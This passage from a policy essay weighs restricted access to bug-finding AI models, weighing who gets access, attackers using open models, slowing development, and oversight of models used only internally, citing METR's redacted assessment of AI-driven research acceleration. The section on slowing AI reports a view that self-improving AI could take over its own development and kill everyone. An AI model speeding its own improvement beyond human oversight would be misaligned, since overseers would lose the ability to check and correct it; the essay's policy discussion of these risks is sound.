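Restricting a model also keeps it from many defenders. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By October it had merged the project with its verification programme for security professionals, Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the faster pace mainly to these companies repairing their own code. The flaws may have been less serious, but the comparison suggests that the number of people able to make repairs limited progress more than the strength of the model did. Paying maintainers might therefore improve security more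 than another month of restricted access would.

### Attackers who don't need the best model

Restricting the strongest models helps only against attackers who would otherwise use them. Anthropic wrote in May that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws, even if they missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting what they found.

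An access limit on new models would not stop attackers from using open models that are already public. Other attackers might buy access illicitly from a vetted customer. A company that knows its customers can more easily trace and close an account that many strangers share, but vetted accounts would be worth more to a reseller.

Ordinary precautions help defend against attackers whichever model they use. Anthropic recommends measures such as multi-factor authentication and comprehensive logs, which improve security even before a patch is available. Defenders can adopt these measures without access to a restricted model.

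### Slowing AI as the aim

Some people want regulation mainly because it would slow progress. PauseAI, for example, proposes a treaty that would halt the training of more powerful models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, fears that AI systems could soon take over the work of improving themselves, known as recursive self-improvement (RSI). He expects this to go badly, and probably to kill everyone, if it happens as fast as current trends suggest. He writes that governments could stop the companies, or that the companies could choose to stop.

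People who want AI development to slow down will count lost revenue and weaker incentives as benefits, but an access limit is a poor way to slow it. A 30-day wait before release gives society an extra month to prepare for each public model, but the company can spend that month building the next one. If the company serves fewer customers, it may have more chips free for research, though less money to buy new ones. A rule meant to slow development has to apply to training or internal use.

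### Models in use only inside companies

Under limits on public access, a company could still use its strongest model to speed up its own research while competitors, academics and the public worked with weaker ones. At the current growth rate of time horizons, an internal model six months ahead of the public one can do tasks about three times as long.

There is some evidence that internal use is already speeding up research. METR studied Anthropic with unusually deep access to its internal data. By Mowshowitz's account, it estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with research. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration became clear only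 with the results of unreleased models.

Thousands of outsiders test a model once it is publicly released, but if a company keeps the model to itself, they depend on what the company chooses to disclose. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern for anyone worried about a race.

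Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Independent evaluators of the kind that Anthropic proposed in June could see such evidence too. Either measure would let someone outside the company examine a model that the public cannot use, but other researchers still could not check the conclusions.
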